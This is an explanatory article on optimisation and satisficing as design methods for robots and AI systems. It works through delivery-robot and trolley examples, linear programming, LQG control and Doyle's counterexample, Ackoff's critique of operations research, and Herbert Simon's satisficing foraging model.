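# Optimisation and satisficing in the design of robots and AI

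## Two ways to judge a design: the best, or good enough

Optimisation and satisficing are two methods of choosing among possible designs. An engineer who optimises ranks the allowed designs on one measure and takes the top one. To satisfice, the engineer first sets standards, then examines designs one after another and takes the first that meets them. People also use both methods for bridges and office purchases. A robot or AI system makes choices itself, so its builders must also decide how it should make them.

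### The parts of each method

In an optimisation problem, the decision variables are the things a designer can change, such as a robot's top speed or the number of its sensors. The objective is the measure the designer wants to make as high or as low as possible. Constraints are conditions that every acceptable option must meet. For example, the designer would reject a robot wider than the doorways, however fast it is.

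Here x is a setting of the decision variables, X is the set of settings that satisfy the constraints, and f(x) is the objective. To optimise is to find an x* in X such that f(x*) ≥ f(x) for every x in X. "Optimal" means only that x* does at least as well on f as every other member of X, so an optimal x* can still be useless. Goodrich, Stirling and Boer (1999) point out in *Satisficing Revisited* that sometimes the best option available is still unacceptable.

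The American social scientist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" in 1956 from "satisfy" and "suffice". Satisficing requires an aspiration level (the standard that counts as good enough), a search through the options and a rule for stopping. In *Satisficing*, a survey of six decades of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) describe the basic procedure. The decision-maker sets an aspiration level and searches until an option meets or exceeds it. If none does within a fixed period, the decision-maker changes the level and searches again.

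The level can be a set of standards rather than a single number. Someone looking for a house can set one standard for price, another for floor area and a third for location, and check each separately. The buyer then does not have to work out how many square metres a shorter journey to work is worth, whereas an optimiser with a single score does.

The aspiration level need not be fixed. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) turns Simon's account into an algorithm in which the level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Simon saw this as an advantage because lowering the standard after a failed search means that a satisfactory solution nearly always exists. This flexibility does little harm when the standard is a sales target, but a designer who relaxes a limit on collisions after every failure will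 eventually approve a dangerous machine.

### The optimal machine as a trope

A design trope is a recurring way of describing design that carries assumptions. For example, "the best machine is the optimal one" assumes that designs can be ranked on one scale, that someone knows the scale, and that the engineer's job is to find the highest-ranked design, although it sounds like a definition.

Scientists are often trained to look for the absolute best solution, according to *Perfection*, a Duke University news article about the mechanical engineer Adrian Bejan. They might find the lowest point of a curve on a blackboard, or adjust a turbojet's rotor blades for a tenth of a percent more efficiency. Bejan was teaching the blackboard example when it struck him that nature does not work this way, and that an evolving system can go with whatever works.

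The trope draws much of its authority from biology, which in turn borrows language from engineering. Boudry and Pigliucci (2013) list examples, such as genes as blueprints and cells as factories with assembly lines, and they grant that assuming optimality is useful for suggesting hypotheses. But "optimal" means different things in the two fields. Vilarroya (2001), in *“Two” Many Optimalities*, points out that a biologist calls a trait optimal when it lets the organism survive and reproduce better than any competing trait would, while an engineer calls a design optimal when it fulfils its functional requirements as well as possible. Those requirements come from a client, and nobody wrote any for an evolved organ such as the eye.

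The trope can also misdescribe what engineers do. In *Artificers, satisficers and optimisers*, Keirl (2023) recalls a case from Walter Vincenti's history of aeronautical engineering in which a group of engineers probably thought they were optimising but in fact produced satisficing solutions. So an engineer's description of a design as "optimal" is weak evidence of the method behind it.

### Three delivery robots

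Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry medicines between wards and can choose from three models. Robot A makes 100 deliveries and has 0.10 near-misses a day, or one close call with a person every ten days. Robot B makes 130 deliveries a day with 0.52 near-misses, or about one every two days. Robot C makes 115 deliveries a day with 0.23 near-misses.

To optimise, the hospital needs one score. An obvious choice is deliveries minus w times near-misses, where w is the number of deliveries the hospital would give up to avoid one near-miss.

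| Robot | Deliveries a day | Near-misses a day | Score at w = 50 | Score at w = 100 | Score at w = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.10 | 95 | 90 | 80 |
| B | 130 | 0.52 | 104 | 78 | 26 |
| C | 115 | 0.23 | 103.5 | 92 | 69 |

B scores best at w = 50, C at w = 100 and A at w = 200. Setting the scores equal in pairs shows that B is best for any w below about 52, C from there to about 115, and A above that. The robots and the measurements are the same in every case, so a design is optimal only for a given w. Testing in the corridors cannot reveal w, because w is a measure of how seriously the hospital takes a near-miss. Critics of optimisation have put much emphasis on this hidden number.

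The hospital could instead satisfice by buying the first robot it finds that makes at least 90 deliveries and has at most 0.3 near-misses a day. A and C meet this standard, but B does not. If the hospital tests the robots in alphabetical order, it buys A and never learns how C performs. If it starts with B, it rejects B and tests another.

The hospital still had to use judgement to choose 90 deliveries and 0.3 near-misses as its standards. Raising the first to 110 would leave only C, and lowering the second to 0.2 would leave only A. The standards also count A and C as equally good, although C makes 15 more deliveries a day, while a robot with 0.31 near-misses fails however many deliveries it makes. Some formal models similarly give every option above the aspiration level the same value, an assumption that Artinger and colleagues call somewhat counterintuitive. But people can discuss the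 standards one at a time, in units they understand. A ward manager can say whether 90 deliveries would cover the day's work, whereas few people could say whether w should be 100 or 120.

Trying every value of w, rather than choosing one, can miss some non-dominated designs in a short list, meaning designs that no rival beats on one count without doing worse on the other. Goodrich and colleagues' statement that the options which win at some weight are exactly the non-dominated ones is therefore too strong for such a list. Suppose we add a robot D with 110 deliveries and 0.20 near-misses. No rival dominates D, but it never wins, because C outscores it at every w below about 167 and A outscores it at every w above 100. A satisficing hospital that considered D first would buy it. The same hospital could also buy a robot that makes 95 deliveries with 0.25 near-misses, which is worse than A on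 both counts, because satisficing doesn't compare one passing robot with another.

### Near relatives of satisficing

Engineers often call a design "good enough" when it comes close to the best. This is approximate optimisation, which uses a different standard from satisficing. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) define both mathematically in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*. An option is ε-optimal if its value falls short of the best option's by less than a small margin ε, and it is satisficing if its value is at least a fixed threshold M.

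A near-best standard and a fixed threshold can lead to different results when a new option arrives. At w = 100, robot C scores 92 and robot A scores 90, so both pass if we accept anything within 5 points of the best. If a manufacturer then brings out a robot that scores 120, A and C fail, though neither has changed. They would still pass a fixed threshold of 85. Reverdy and colleagues treat the search for a probably near-best option as one form of satisficing, so readers of this literature have to check which standard an author means.

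Optimisation under constraints is easier still to confuse with satisficing, because both involve limits. Tell the hospital to maximise deliveries subject to at most 0.3 near-misses, and it must compare all the robots that pass and take C. The objective keeps pulling after the constraint is met. Suppose the robot has a speed dial, and that deliveries and near-misses both rise with speed. The constrained optimiser turns the dial up until near-misses reach exactly 0.3 and leaves it there, with no margin if the measurements were slightly wrong. The satisficer stops at the first setting that meets both standards, which may lie well inside the limit. (It may also lie right on it. Satisficing permits a margin and does not guarantee one.)

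A designer who drops the objective and keeps the constraints only has to find a point that satisfies them all, which mathematicians call feasibility-seeking. *A new theorem of alternatives leading to sufficient conditions* (2026) cites Simon to support a method built on algorithms of this kind, arguing that aiming for the optimum can waste time, energy and resources.

One way defenders of optimisation can treat satisficing as a form of optimisation is to assign a value of 1 to every option that meets the standard and 0 to every option that fails, then maximise that value. This is mathematically correct, and Simon proposed such a two-valued function as a simplification. But someone still has to choose the threshold, and all the passing options tie for first place.

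The other is to include the resources used in searching in the objective, so that stopping early becomes optimal. Goodrich and colleagues reply that this is constrained optimisation with a modified criterion, and that its advocates do not explain how a decision-maker would arrive at that criterion. Still, optimising sometimes produces a satisficing rule, as Artinger and colleagues observe of the "secretary problem". An employer sees applicants in random order, can rank each only against those already seen, and must accept or reject each on the spot. The employer has the best chance of hiring the top applicant by letting about the first 37 per cent go by, then taking the first who beats them all. The mathematicians' derivation of this rule depends on knowing how many applicants there are and that they come in random order. Simon worked out a similar rule for selling a house, and remarked that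 the seller would need almost complete information about future offers to use it.

### Who is choosing: the designer or the machine

The hospital chooses which machine to buy from A, B and C. Once installed, the robot makes its own choices, such as which corridor to take and whether to wait for a trolley to pass. Either method can be used for choosing the machine and for the machine's own choices, and the two need not match. A hospital may satisfice by buying the first robot that meets its requirements, and that robot may optimise its routes by computing the shortest path. An engineer may also build a robot that satisfices by taking the first clear corridor it finds, but optimise the design by running thousands of simulations to find the threshold for "clear" that gives the highest score.

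Goodrich and colleagues asked, "who resolves the tradeoffs, the designer or the machine?" They wanted machines that could regulate their own behaviour. In their scheme, a machine continues what it is doing as long as the benefit is at least b times the cost, and must switch only when the benefit falls below that level. Their example is a driver who follows a slow car for miles on an empty road. Overtaking would be better, but following is good enough, and few people would call the driver irrational. The number b has the same role as w in the hospital's formula, and somebody again has to choose its value.

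Satisficing by the machine itself can be studied in multi-armed bandit problems, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") with unknown average payoffs and learns only from the rewards it receives. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives the simplest satisficing rule: the agent chooses the arm with the highest average reward so far if that average is above the aspiration level, and otherwise picks an arm at random.

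Maximising total reward is a harder task. Reverdy and colleagues cite a classic result of Lai and Robbins that any good policy must try each inferior arm a number of times that grows at least logarithmically with the time available, so the agent never quite stops checking. An agent that only has to find an arm within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, can stop after a finite number of trials. That number is of the order of (1/ε²) log(1/δ), so halving ε roughly quadruples the trials needed.

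Here too, satisficing can give the same result as optimising. *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (2021) notes that an aspiration level set between the values of the best and second-best options makes a satisficing agent keep exploring until it finds the best one. But setting the level there deliberately requires knowing roughly what the two best options are worth, which is what the agent is trying to learn. The paper also suggests setting the level by business goals, which is more practical.

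*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* starts from the fact that a real program usually cannot work out the optimal action before the situation changes. It therefore requires the program to be optimal, rather than each action. A chess program is bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine would have better expected performance under tournament rules, even if it plays many moves that a perfect player would not. Calling such a program "optimal" describes the designer's choice. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes present-day AI agents as satisficing, since they cannot compute the best policy over all possible futures and must produce a course of action that looks adequate. This is a proposed way to think about the agents' actions, and it is compatible with their makers having optimised heavily during training.

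### Three reasons to settle for good enough

The first reason is that nobody can compute the best option, or that computing it takes more effort than it is worth. Chess has about 10^120 possible games, and Artinger and colleagues list scheduling, capital budgeting and itinerary planning among everyday problems that are intractable in the same sense. This reason weakens as computers improve, at least for problems of moderate size.

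Designers may also be unsure what the objective is, and faster computers do not solve that problem. Reverdy and colleagues give a poorly defined objective as a reason to satisfice, alongside the computation that optimising requires. The hospital may discover only after a month that patients hate the noise, which a score based on deliveries and near-misses would have missed. Artinger and colleagues found that satisficing rules can outperform complex strategies when the future is uncertain, while optimisation typically does better when all the probabilities are known. Such comparisons score each strategy on a known measure, such as profit or accuracy of prediction, so they support satisficing when the world is uncertain more than when designers are unsure what they want.

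People may also know what they want but disagree with each other. Suppose the hospital's logistics manager thinks w is 50 and its safety officer thinks it is 200. The manager's best design is then B and the officer's is A, and neither can show that the other is wrong. They might still both sign a specification of 90 deliveries and 0.3 near-misses. Reverdy and colleagues argue formally that satisficing stays well defined when several measures compete, whereas maximising may need more information about preferences to be well defined.

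A specification does not always settle the disagreement, however. Keirl quotes the design theorist Donald Schön, who counted "value conflict" among the situations that technical problem-solving handles badly. His criticism applies to Simon's method as well as to optimisation. If the manager insists on at least 110 deliveries and the safety officer on no more than 0.2 near-misses, none of the three robots meets both standards, and the two must again argue over which one to relax.

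## Optimal machines: operations research and control theory, 1940s to 1970s

A hospital can compare three robots by hand, but a factory planner may face more possible schedules than anyone could list, and an autopilot has to choose a new rudder angle many times a second. Advice to find the best option was useless for problems like these until somebody could compute it. Between 1939 and 1960, mathematicians worked out how to do so for production plans, sequences of decisions and machines under continuous control, which made optimality a practical goal for engineers.

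### Linear programming

Operational research, the scientific study of how an organisation should run its operations, began in Britain as the country prepared for war in the late 1930s. *The futures of OR* (Pidd, 2001) describes physical scientists who refused to be confined to designing better gadgets and studied military tactics instead. The Americans adopted the subject as "operations research". Its early reputation owed little to optimisation. *Some dangerous misconceptions concerning operational research and applied systems analysis* (Tomlinson, 1981) dates some of the subject's most spectacular successes to 1937–1945, when it had no special techniques.

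The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed a method for what is now called linear programming in 1939, while working out how a plywood trust should divide work among its machines. George Dantzig, a mathematician with the US Air Force, arrived at the same kind of problem independently and devised the simplex method for solving it in 1947. "Programming" then meant planning. The problem is to choose quantities x₁, …, xₙ that maximise a weighted sum c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ while keeping other weighted sums of the same quantities within fixed limits.

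Suppose a workshop earns £36 on each pump and £20 on each fan. A pump takes one hour of machining and two of assembly, and a fan takes one hour of each. Each week the workshop has 48 hours of machining and 72 of assembly. On a graph, the plans within both limits fill a four-sided region, and because profit changes at a steady rate in any direction, some corner of the region is at least as good as every other plan. The simplex method moves from corner to corner for as long as profit rises. Starting from no production, it goes to 36 pumps (£1,296) and then to 24 pumps and 24 fans (£1,344). The next corner, 48 fans, is worth £960, so the method stops. With hundreds of products nobody could draw the graph, but the method still works and usually visits a tiny fraction of the corners.

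The best plan depends on the prices and the hours. If the profit on a pump rises above £40, the best plan switches to 36 pumps and no fans. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, described the field as using scientific method to help choose among alternative means to our ends, which leaves the choice of ends to others. Ackoff and Sasieni, in *Fundamentals of Operations Research*, likewise call a solution optimal only relative to a model.

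*On the Squandering of Resources and Profits via Linear Programming* objects that linear programming teaches people to optimise within a system's limits without asking how the system came to have them. If the workshop retrained some staff, so that eight machining hours became assembly hours, it could make 40 pumps and earn £1,440, which is 7 per cent more than the "optimal" plan, from the same 120 hours of labour. A planner could add the split of hours to the program as another decision variable, but only if they thought to do so.

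### Dynamic programming

Many problems involve a series of decisions, each of which changes the options for the next. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, developed a general method for solving such problems in the 1950s and named it dynamic programming.

A delivery robot that crosses a building in 20 stages, with three corridors to choose from at each, has 3²⁰ possible routes, or about 3.5 billion. Bellman's method starts at the far end and works backwards. For each corridor in the second-last stage, it finds and stores the lowest cost of finishing, then uses the stored costs to do the same for the stage before. Each step back takes nine sums, so finding the best route takes fewer than 200. In symbols, V(s) = min [c(s, a) + V(s′)], where V(s) is the lowest cost of finishing from state s, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and s′ is the state that follows. The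 minimum runs over all available actions.

The calculation gives the best action from every state, so if someone pushes a robot into the wrong corridor, it doesn't need to recalculate. But a machine with ten state variables, each measured to 100 levels, has 10²⁰ states, and no computer can store a figure for each. Bellman called this problem the curse of dimensionality.

### Kalman's regulator

In 1960 Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-American engineer, published the solution to a class of control problems that escapes the curse. Let x be a list of a machine's deviations from where it should be, such as errors in height, pitch and speed, and let u be a list of commands to its motors. The machine must be linear, meaning that dx/dt = Ax + Bu for fixed matrices A and B. The designer wants small deviations without violent commands, and expresses this as a cost to minimise:

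J = ∫ (x′Qx + u′Ru) dt, taken from now into the indefinite future.

The prime turns a column of numbers into a row. If Q has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, x′Qx is q₁x₁² + q₂x₂² + …, a weighted sum of squared errors. The term u′Ru measures effort in the same way. This problem is called the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR.

For this class, the lowest achievable cost from any state has the form x′Px, where P is a fixed symmetric matrix. With ten state variables, P contains 55 distinct numbers, and these replace Bellman's 10²⁰. Before the machine runs, a computer finds them by solving the Riccati equation, A′P + PA − PBR⁻¹B′P + Q = 0. The machine then applies u = −Kx, where K = R⁻¹B′P, so it only has to multiply its current deviations by a fixed table of numbers, called gains.

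Engineers had good reasons to like optimal control. Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design* lists three: the method is automated and handles many inputs and outputs at once, it takes reasonable computing effort, and it gives an absolute scale of merit that shows the limits of performance. The scale is useful even to someone who builds a different controller, because it shows how far that controller falls short of the optimum on the criterion J. Bernhardsson and Åström also note that optimal control was used in the space programme and aircraft design, where good models were often available.

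But the designer has to supply Q and R, the weighting matrices in the Riccati equation. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Loop Transfer Recovery* states that a designer would pick them heuristically, to give a reasonable response. In practice, the designer tries a pair of matrices, simulates the machine, and changes the weights if it moves too abruptly or too slowly. Solving the equation for given weights is optimisation, but the search for weights is closer to satisficing because it stops when the behaviour looks acceptable.

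### Two optimal controllers

A one-variable case shows how much the optimal control depends on the weights. Let x be a trolley's distance from its mark and u its speed, so that the rate of change of x equals u. The quantity to minimise is J = ∫ (qx² + ru²) dt, where q and r are the weights.

Try the rule u = −kx, in which the trolley's speed is proportional to its distance from the mark. The distance then shrinks as x₀e^(−kt), where x₀ is the starting distance, and the integral comes to

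J = ½x₀²(q/k + rk).

A small k leaves the trolley far from its mark for too long, while a large k makes it move too fast. Setting the derivative of the cost with respect to k to zero gives −q/k² + r = 0, so the best gain is k = √(q/r). No other rule does better, because with this k the cost of any control that brings the trolley to its mark equals √(qr)x₀² + ∫ r(u + kx)² dt, and the integral is never negative and is zero only if u = −kx throughout.

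The optimal gain is therefore 1 when q/r = 1 and 10 when q/r = 100. The table compares the two controllers for a trolley that starts one metre from its mark.

| | Gain 1 | Gain 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting speed | 1 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Time to come within 1 cm | 4.6 s | 0.46 s |
| Delay at which it becomes unstable | 1.57 s | 0.157 s |
| Cost J if q = 1, r = 1 | 1 | 5.05 |
| Cost J if q = 100, r = 1 | 50.5 | 10 |

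One trolley starts at walking pace and the other at the speed of an Olympic sprinter. Each is optimal by its own standard, but its cost is about five times the minimum by the other's. The ratio q/r has the same role here as w in the hospital's score.

The row on delay matters in practice because a trolley that acts on a position measured τ seconds ago overshoots, corrects too late and overshoots again. These swings grow once kτ exceeds π/2. The faster controller can therefore tolerate only a tenth as much sensor delay as the slower one, but J contains no term for delay.

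### What happens when the model is slightly wrong

Control engineers raised doubts within a decade or so. Some had proposed quadratic optimal control for keeping industrial plants near a steady state. In *Good, bad, or optimal?*, Rosenbrock and McMorran (1971) concluded that such control was usually not feasible and could have serious defects when it was feasible. One general obstacle is that the regulator's formula needs every component of the state x, and a chemical plant rarely has a sensor for each.

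The standard remedy is to estimate the missing components. A Kalman filter runs a model of the machine alongside the real one and corrects the model whenever its predictions differ from the noisy measurements. The regulator then treats the estimates as the true state. Engineers call the combination linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, where "Gaussian" refers to the bell-shaped distribution it assumes for the noise. If the model is exact, LQG gives the lowest possible average cost.

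No model is exact, so engineers check a controller's margins, which measure how wrong the model can be before the machine becomes unstable. Suppose a motor delivers m times the effect the designer assumed. The gain margin is the range of m over which the machine stays stable. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can tolerate. A regulator with access to the true state is guaranteed generous margins, which Bernhardsson and Åström give as any m from one half upwards and a phase margin of 60 degrees. Engineers wanted to know whether LQG had similar guarantees.

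The whole abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, reads "There are none." John Doyle, who did the work for Honeywell, proved it with a counterexample that has only two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w  
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w  
y = x₁ + v

Without control, this machine moves further and further from its resting point. The controller receives only y, which is x₁ plus sensor noise v of strength 1. Another noise, w, of strength σ, disturbs the machine itself. The aim is to minimise the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Solving the two optimisation problems gives a regulator with both gains equal to f = 2 + √(4 + q) and a filter with both gains equal to d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

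If the motor's true strength is m but the filter still uses the value 1, whether the machine settles depends on a polynomial whose roots are the growth rates of its motions. The motions die away only if all the polynomial's coefficients are positive. The constant term is 1 + (1 − m)df, which is negative when m exceeds 1 + 1/(df).

With q = σ = 1, df is about 17.9, and the optimal controller becomes unstable if the motor is 6 per cent stronger or about 8 per cent weaker than expected. With q = σ = 100, a motor 0.7 per cent stronger is enough, and with q = σ = 10,000, one about a hundredth of one per cent stronger. A designer can make df as large as desired, so no percentage is safe for every LQG controller. Doyle also observed that putting less weight on control effort, or assuming more noise, was a customary way to make a design less sensitive, but that both make this one more fragile.

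Doyle showed that optimality does not guarantee an LQG controller a good margin. Many LQG designs do have good margins, and his practical conclusion was that designers must test each one. The optimisation assumes that m is exactly 1, so failing at m = 1.06 does not affect a controller's score on J.

### Ackoff against optimisation

Russell Ackoff's criticism went beyond how margins were tested. He had been president of the Operations Research Society of America in 1956–57 and had co-written one of the field's first textbooks, but in the 1970s he became a critic of it. In *Optimization+objectivity=opt out* (Ackoff, 1977) and again in *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (Ackoff, 1979), he criticised the field's idea of optimisation and its pursuit of objectivity. The later paper blamed both for making the field's methods increasingly inappropriate.

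Ackoff held that managers face "messes", tangles of changing problems that affect one another and involve people with conflicting aims. An analyst reduces the mess to a problem and the problem to a model, then optimises the model. INFORMS's *Memories of Russ Ackoff (1919-2009)* (2009) quotes his 1972 complaint that each of these reductions was a murder. Pidd reports that Ackoff also accused practitioners of choosing and distorting situations to suit their favourite techniques. Over the same decades, Herbert Simon objected that managers lack the information such models assume, but Ackoff's complaint would apply even if they had it.

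The "objectivity" in Ackoff's title concerns the analyst's own position. In a passage in ISSS's *Objectivity in Science (Ackoff)*, he argues that science as a whole is objective only when scientists have taken all possible values into account, not when they avoid value judgements. Objectivity is therefore an ideal that no single study attains. On this view, an analyst who maximises profit for a client has taken a side, even if the arithmetic is neutral. Pidd worries that rationality becomes a weapon, because if the calculation contains no mistakes, anyone who opposes the plan looks irrational, including a worker whose job it abolishes. C. West Churchman, Ackoff's co-author on the early textbook, had also made ethics central. Ormerod and Ulrich (2013), in *Operational research and ethics*, credit him as the first to question the field's basic value assumptions systematically.

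Ackoff wanted analysts to help people plan for themselves and design the future they wanted, instead of predicting one and preparing for it. Americans paid limited attention, according to INFORMS, while the British argued about his papers for years. In *Paradigm Change in Operations Research*, Kirby (2007) links the British "crisis of confidence" partly to the end of the post-war boom, when companies cut or closed their research groups, so the mathematics was not the only cause.

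Hansen (1989) replied to Ackoff that the classical approach based on mathematical programming remained valid. Pidd (2000) agreed with Ackoff that messy strategic questions needed a different method, but thought he was probably wrong to leave mathematics out of strategy, because firms had since come to rely on large optimisation models to set prices. Pidd also points out that Ackoff was mainly criticising academic research in the United States and was not attacking tactical work such as scheduling.

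Tomlinson reported that only 15 per cent of the operational research group's tasks at Britain's National Coal Board had a clear question and a definite answer, yet those tasks saved more than twice what the group cost. Managers also enthusiastically supported the other 85 per cent, which mostly helped them understand their situation. Sometimes a manager learned so much while the analyst was building a model that nobody needed the finished one. Tomlinson concluded that the model is "essential but it is not central". His figures support Ackoff's account of what managers need, but they also suggest that well-defined problems were worth solving.

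### Robust control

Control engineers could answer Doyle more directly than operations researchers could answer Ackoff, because Doyle had identified something missing from the calculation. Doyle suggested designing the filter for noise that does not exist. In a version of his machine with q = 1 where noise enters only through the motor, a filter designed for the true noise, of strength 1, tolerates a motor 8 per cent too strong. If the designer pretends that the noise has strength one million, the motor can be six times too strong. The estimates are then worse than they could be under the real noise, so J goes up, but the engineer accepts this to get a machine that works.

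Others changed the objective. *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981) formulates the reduction of sensitivity as an optimisation problem and shows that uncertainty about the machine limits how much feedback can achieve. This approach grew into H-infinity control. For each controller, γ is the largest ratio, over all possible disturbances, of the size of the resulting error to the size of the disturbance. The designer chooses the controller with the smallest γ, which minimises the worst case, whereas LQG minimises an average.

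The worst case also covers errors in the model. Engineers treat whatever the model leaves out as an unknown component that feeds disturbances back into the loop. If that component amplifies signals by less than 1/γ, its effects shrink on each trip round the loop and the machine stays stable. A designer who can bound the modelling error can therefore guarantee stability despite it, a kind of guarantee that LQG lacks.

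In 1988, Doyle and his co-authors described LQG as the optimal control theory of the 1960s and H-infinity as one still being developed. The "plant" in their setup includes all the weighting functions, which the designer chooses to mark some errors and frequencies as more important than others. The designer also decides how much modelling error to allow for. Allowing for too little leaves the machine vulnerable, while allowing for too much makes it sluggish all the time to protect against an event that may never happen. Robust control fixed the fault Doyle had found by optimising something else, but it did not answer Ackoff's question of whose aims the weights express.

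### Optimisation-based control in robots, 2025–2026

Engineers still use Kalman's regulator in 2025 and 2026 to balance robots and to hold them close to a planned path. They also widely use a descendant, model predictive control, in legged robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. The robot's computer chooses a series of commands that minimises a cost function much like J over a short horizon, often about a second for a walking robot. It carries out only the first command, measures the result and solves the problem again, many times a second.

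This method can include constraints, which the 1960 formula cannot. For example, the designer can give the trolley with q/r = 100 a speed limit of 1.5 m/s without changing the weights. This removes the weights' most dangerous consequence, a starting speed of 10 m/s. The optimal plan is now to travel at the limit for the first 85 centimetres and then slow down under the old rule, u = −10x. The trolley comes within a centimetre of the mark in 0.84 seconds instead of 0.46.

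Many walking robots now run neural networks that engineers have trained in simulation, with a reward function in place of the cost J. To avoid Doyle's problem, the engineers vary the simulated robot's mass, friction, motor strength and delays during training, so that the network cannot rely on one exact model. They usually optimise average performance over these variations rather than the worst case, and they have to choose the range themselves.

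## Good enough as a design rule: Herbert Simon and the engineering office, from 1947

Bellman's employer, the RAND Corporation, also paid for early work on the rival method, satisficing. Herbert Simon was a consultant there when he drafted the paper that first expressed satisficing mathematically. He knew the optimisers' tools well, and in 1952 he had applied the theory of automatic control to factory production. His doubts about optimisation came from studying how people in offices make decisions.

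### From a city playground to a theory of choice

In 1935, as a student, Simon studied how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. The school board and the city's public works department shared the job, and they disagreed about how much to spend on play leaders and how much on upkeep. Simon's economics classes had taught him that they should compare the benefit of the last dollar spent on each, but he found no sign that anyone did.

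Herbert Simon argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that administrators cannot choose perfectly. To do so, they would have to think of every option, foresee all its consequences and judge in advance how much each would matter. Real administrators do only a fraction of this, and their organisations make the task easier by giving each of them a narrow goal, a budget and some rules. But the book still treated perfect rationality as the standard that people fall short of. Simon wanted to change that standard by the time he wrote *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which said that "economic man" needed fairly drastic revision, and so did "his brother", the administrative man of Simon's own book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the name for his alternative, "bounded rationality", to a book he published in 1957.

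Under Simon's 1955 rule, the chooser first decides which outcomes would be satisfactory, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Someone who finds such an action doesn't need to know how likely each outcome is, because all of them are acceptable.

Simon tried the idea on chess, where eight moves by each player can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. He took two positions from the middle of a game and looked for a clearly winning line instead of scoring every position. He had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each. The saving was very large, though two positions give only a rough estimate of it.

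He also showed how to satisfice with linear programming. The planner replaces the goal of maximising profit with a further limit, a minimum profit. If the minimum for the workshop in the previous section is £1,200 a week, its planner can stop at the simplex method's first corner, 36 pumps, which earns £1,296, £48 less than the best plan. Stopping there saves only one step, and mathematicians have since shown that for linear programs in general, finding a plan within all the limits can be about as hard as finding the best one. Satisficing saves far more work in problems like chess.

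Simon gave three situations in which it is hard to assign a single score and a chooser can set several aspiration levels instead: a group whose members want different things, a person weighing salary against climate and prestige, and an action with several possible results. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) applies this approach to portfolios of projects. It gives a condition under which one portfolio is more likely than another to meet a whole set of aspiration levels, and it includes a tolerance to represent Simon's idea that people treat these levels as approximate.

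If the search fails, the chooser can lower the standard or look for more options. Simon called an organism more persistent the more it relied on looking further. He had seen people look further when he gave friends and students a problem about a hot-dog stand whose profits depended heavily on an unpredictable event. They were extremely reluctant to pick from the options he offered and tried to invent safer ones. Simon agreed that one could calculate the optimal amount of persistence if payoffs and search costs were measurable in the same units, but he held that the chooser generally knows neither the costs nor the weights.

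### An organism that only has to eat

In his next paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon asked how little intelligence a creature needs to survive. He imagined an organism that needs only food and lives in a maze of branching paths, where a few branch points each hold a heap of food big enough for one meal. It wanders at random until it sees a heap, takes the direct path to it, eats, and rests until it needs to search again.

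Four numbers decide whether it lives:

- p is the fraction of branch points that have food.
- d is the number of paths leading on from each branch point.
- v is the number of moves ahead that the organism can see.
- H is the number of moves it can make between meals before it starves.

The organism can see d points one move away, d² points two moves away, and dᵛ points at the limit of its sight. Each move therefore brings dᵛ new points into view, and the chance that none of them has food is (1 − p) multiplied by itself dᵛ times. Food at the limit of sight takes v moves to reach, so the organism has H − v moves in which to spot some. Its chance of starving before the next meal is

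Q = (1 − p)^((H − v)dᵛ).

Simon supposed that one point in 10,000 has food, that ten paths leave each point, that the organism sees three moves ahead, and that H − v is 100. Each move then reveals 1,000 new points and has a 9.5 per cent chance of revealing food. In 100 moves the organism sees 100,000 points, and the chance that all are empty is about 1 in 22,000. (Simon printed 1 in 10,000 because he put the chance of revealing food at 8.8 per cent a move. The error does not affect his argument.) The table changes one value at a time.

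| Change to Simon's example | Chance of starving before the next meal |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 22,000 |
| 133 moves in which to spot food | 1 in 600,000 |
| Half as much food in the maze | 1 in 150 |
| Sight of four moves | Less than 1 in 10⁴³ |
| Sight of two moves | 37 per cent |
| No sight at all | 99 per cent |

Once the organism sees food, it takes the shortest path there, so it optimises over a distance of three moves. It never looks for the nearest heap in the maze or the richest region, and it has no score to maximise over its life. It also has time to spare, because an average search takes between 10 and 11 moves, plus three to reach the food, and its store lasts 103 moves.

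Simon then gave the organism other needs, such as water, to meet in its spare time. It searches for whatever is running low, and as long as its stores are large enough, it never has to weigh thirst against hunger. Collins, in *Simon's Models of My Life*, quotes Simon's later summary that simple choice mechanisms could meet "several incommensurable needs" in an uncertain environment.

The result depends heavily on the maze. Halving the food multiplies the risk of starvation by about 150, and the organism has no rivals that might eat the heap first. Even at a risk of 1 in 22,000 per meal, the organism has more than a one in three chance of starving within 10,000 meals. A designer who borrows the formula has to decide how long the machine must last before deciding what risk per meal is good enough. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose modern computer version, shows how much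 vision and fairly direct movement matter when resources are rare.

Simon later turned the model into a short story, which Club Troppo's *A short story by Herbert Simon* (2020) reprints. Hugo lives alone in a castle of windowless rooms, each with four or five glass doors that lock behind him. A few rooms contain a meal. When he is hungry, he walks until he sees one, usually within an hour or two. He spends about ten hours a day daydreaming and looking at murals.

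The narrator remarks that with better mathematics Hugo could have estimated how common the dining rooms were. Hugo takes almost ten minutes to cross a room and can see five or six rooms ahead. If each room has four doors and he can see five rooms ahead, each move shows him 4⁵, or 1,024, new rooms. He makes six to twelve moves before he spots a table, so roughly one room in 6,000 to 12,000 has food, which is close to the figure in the paper.

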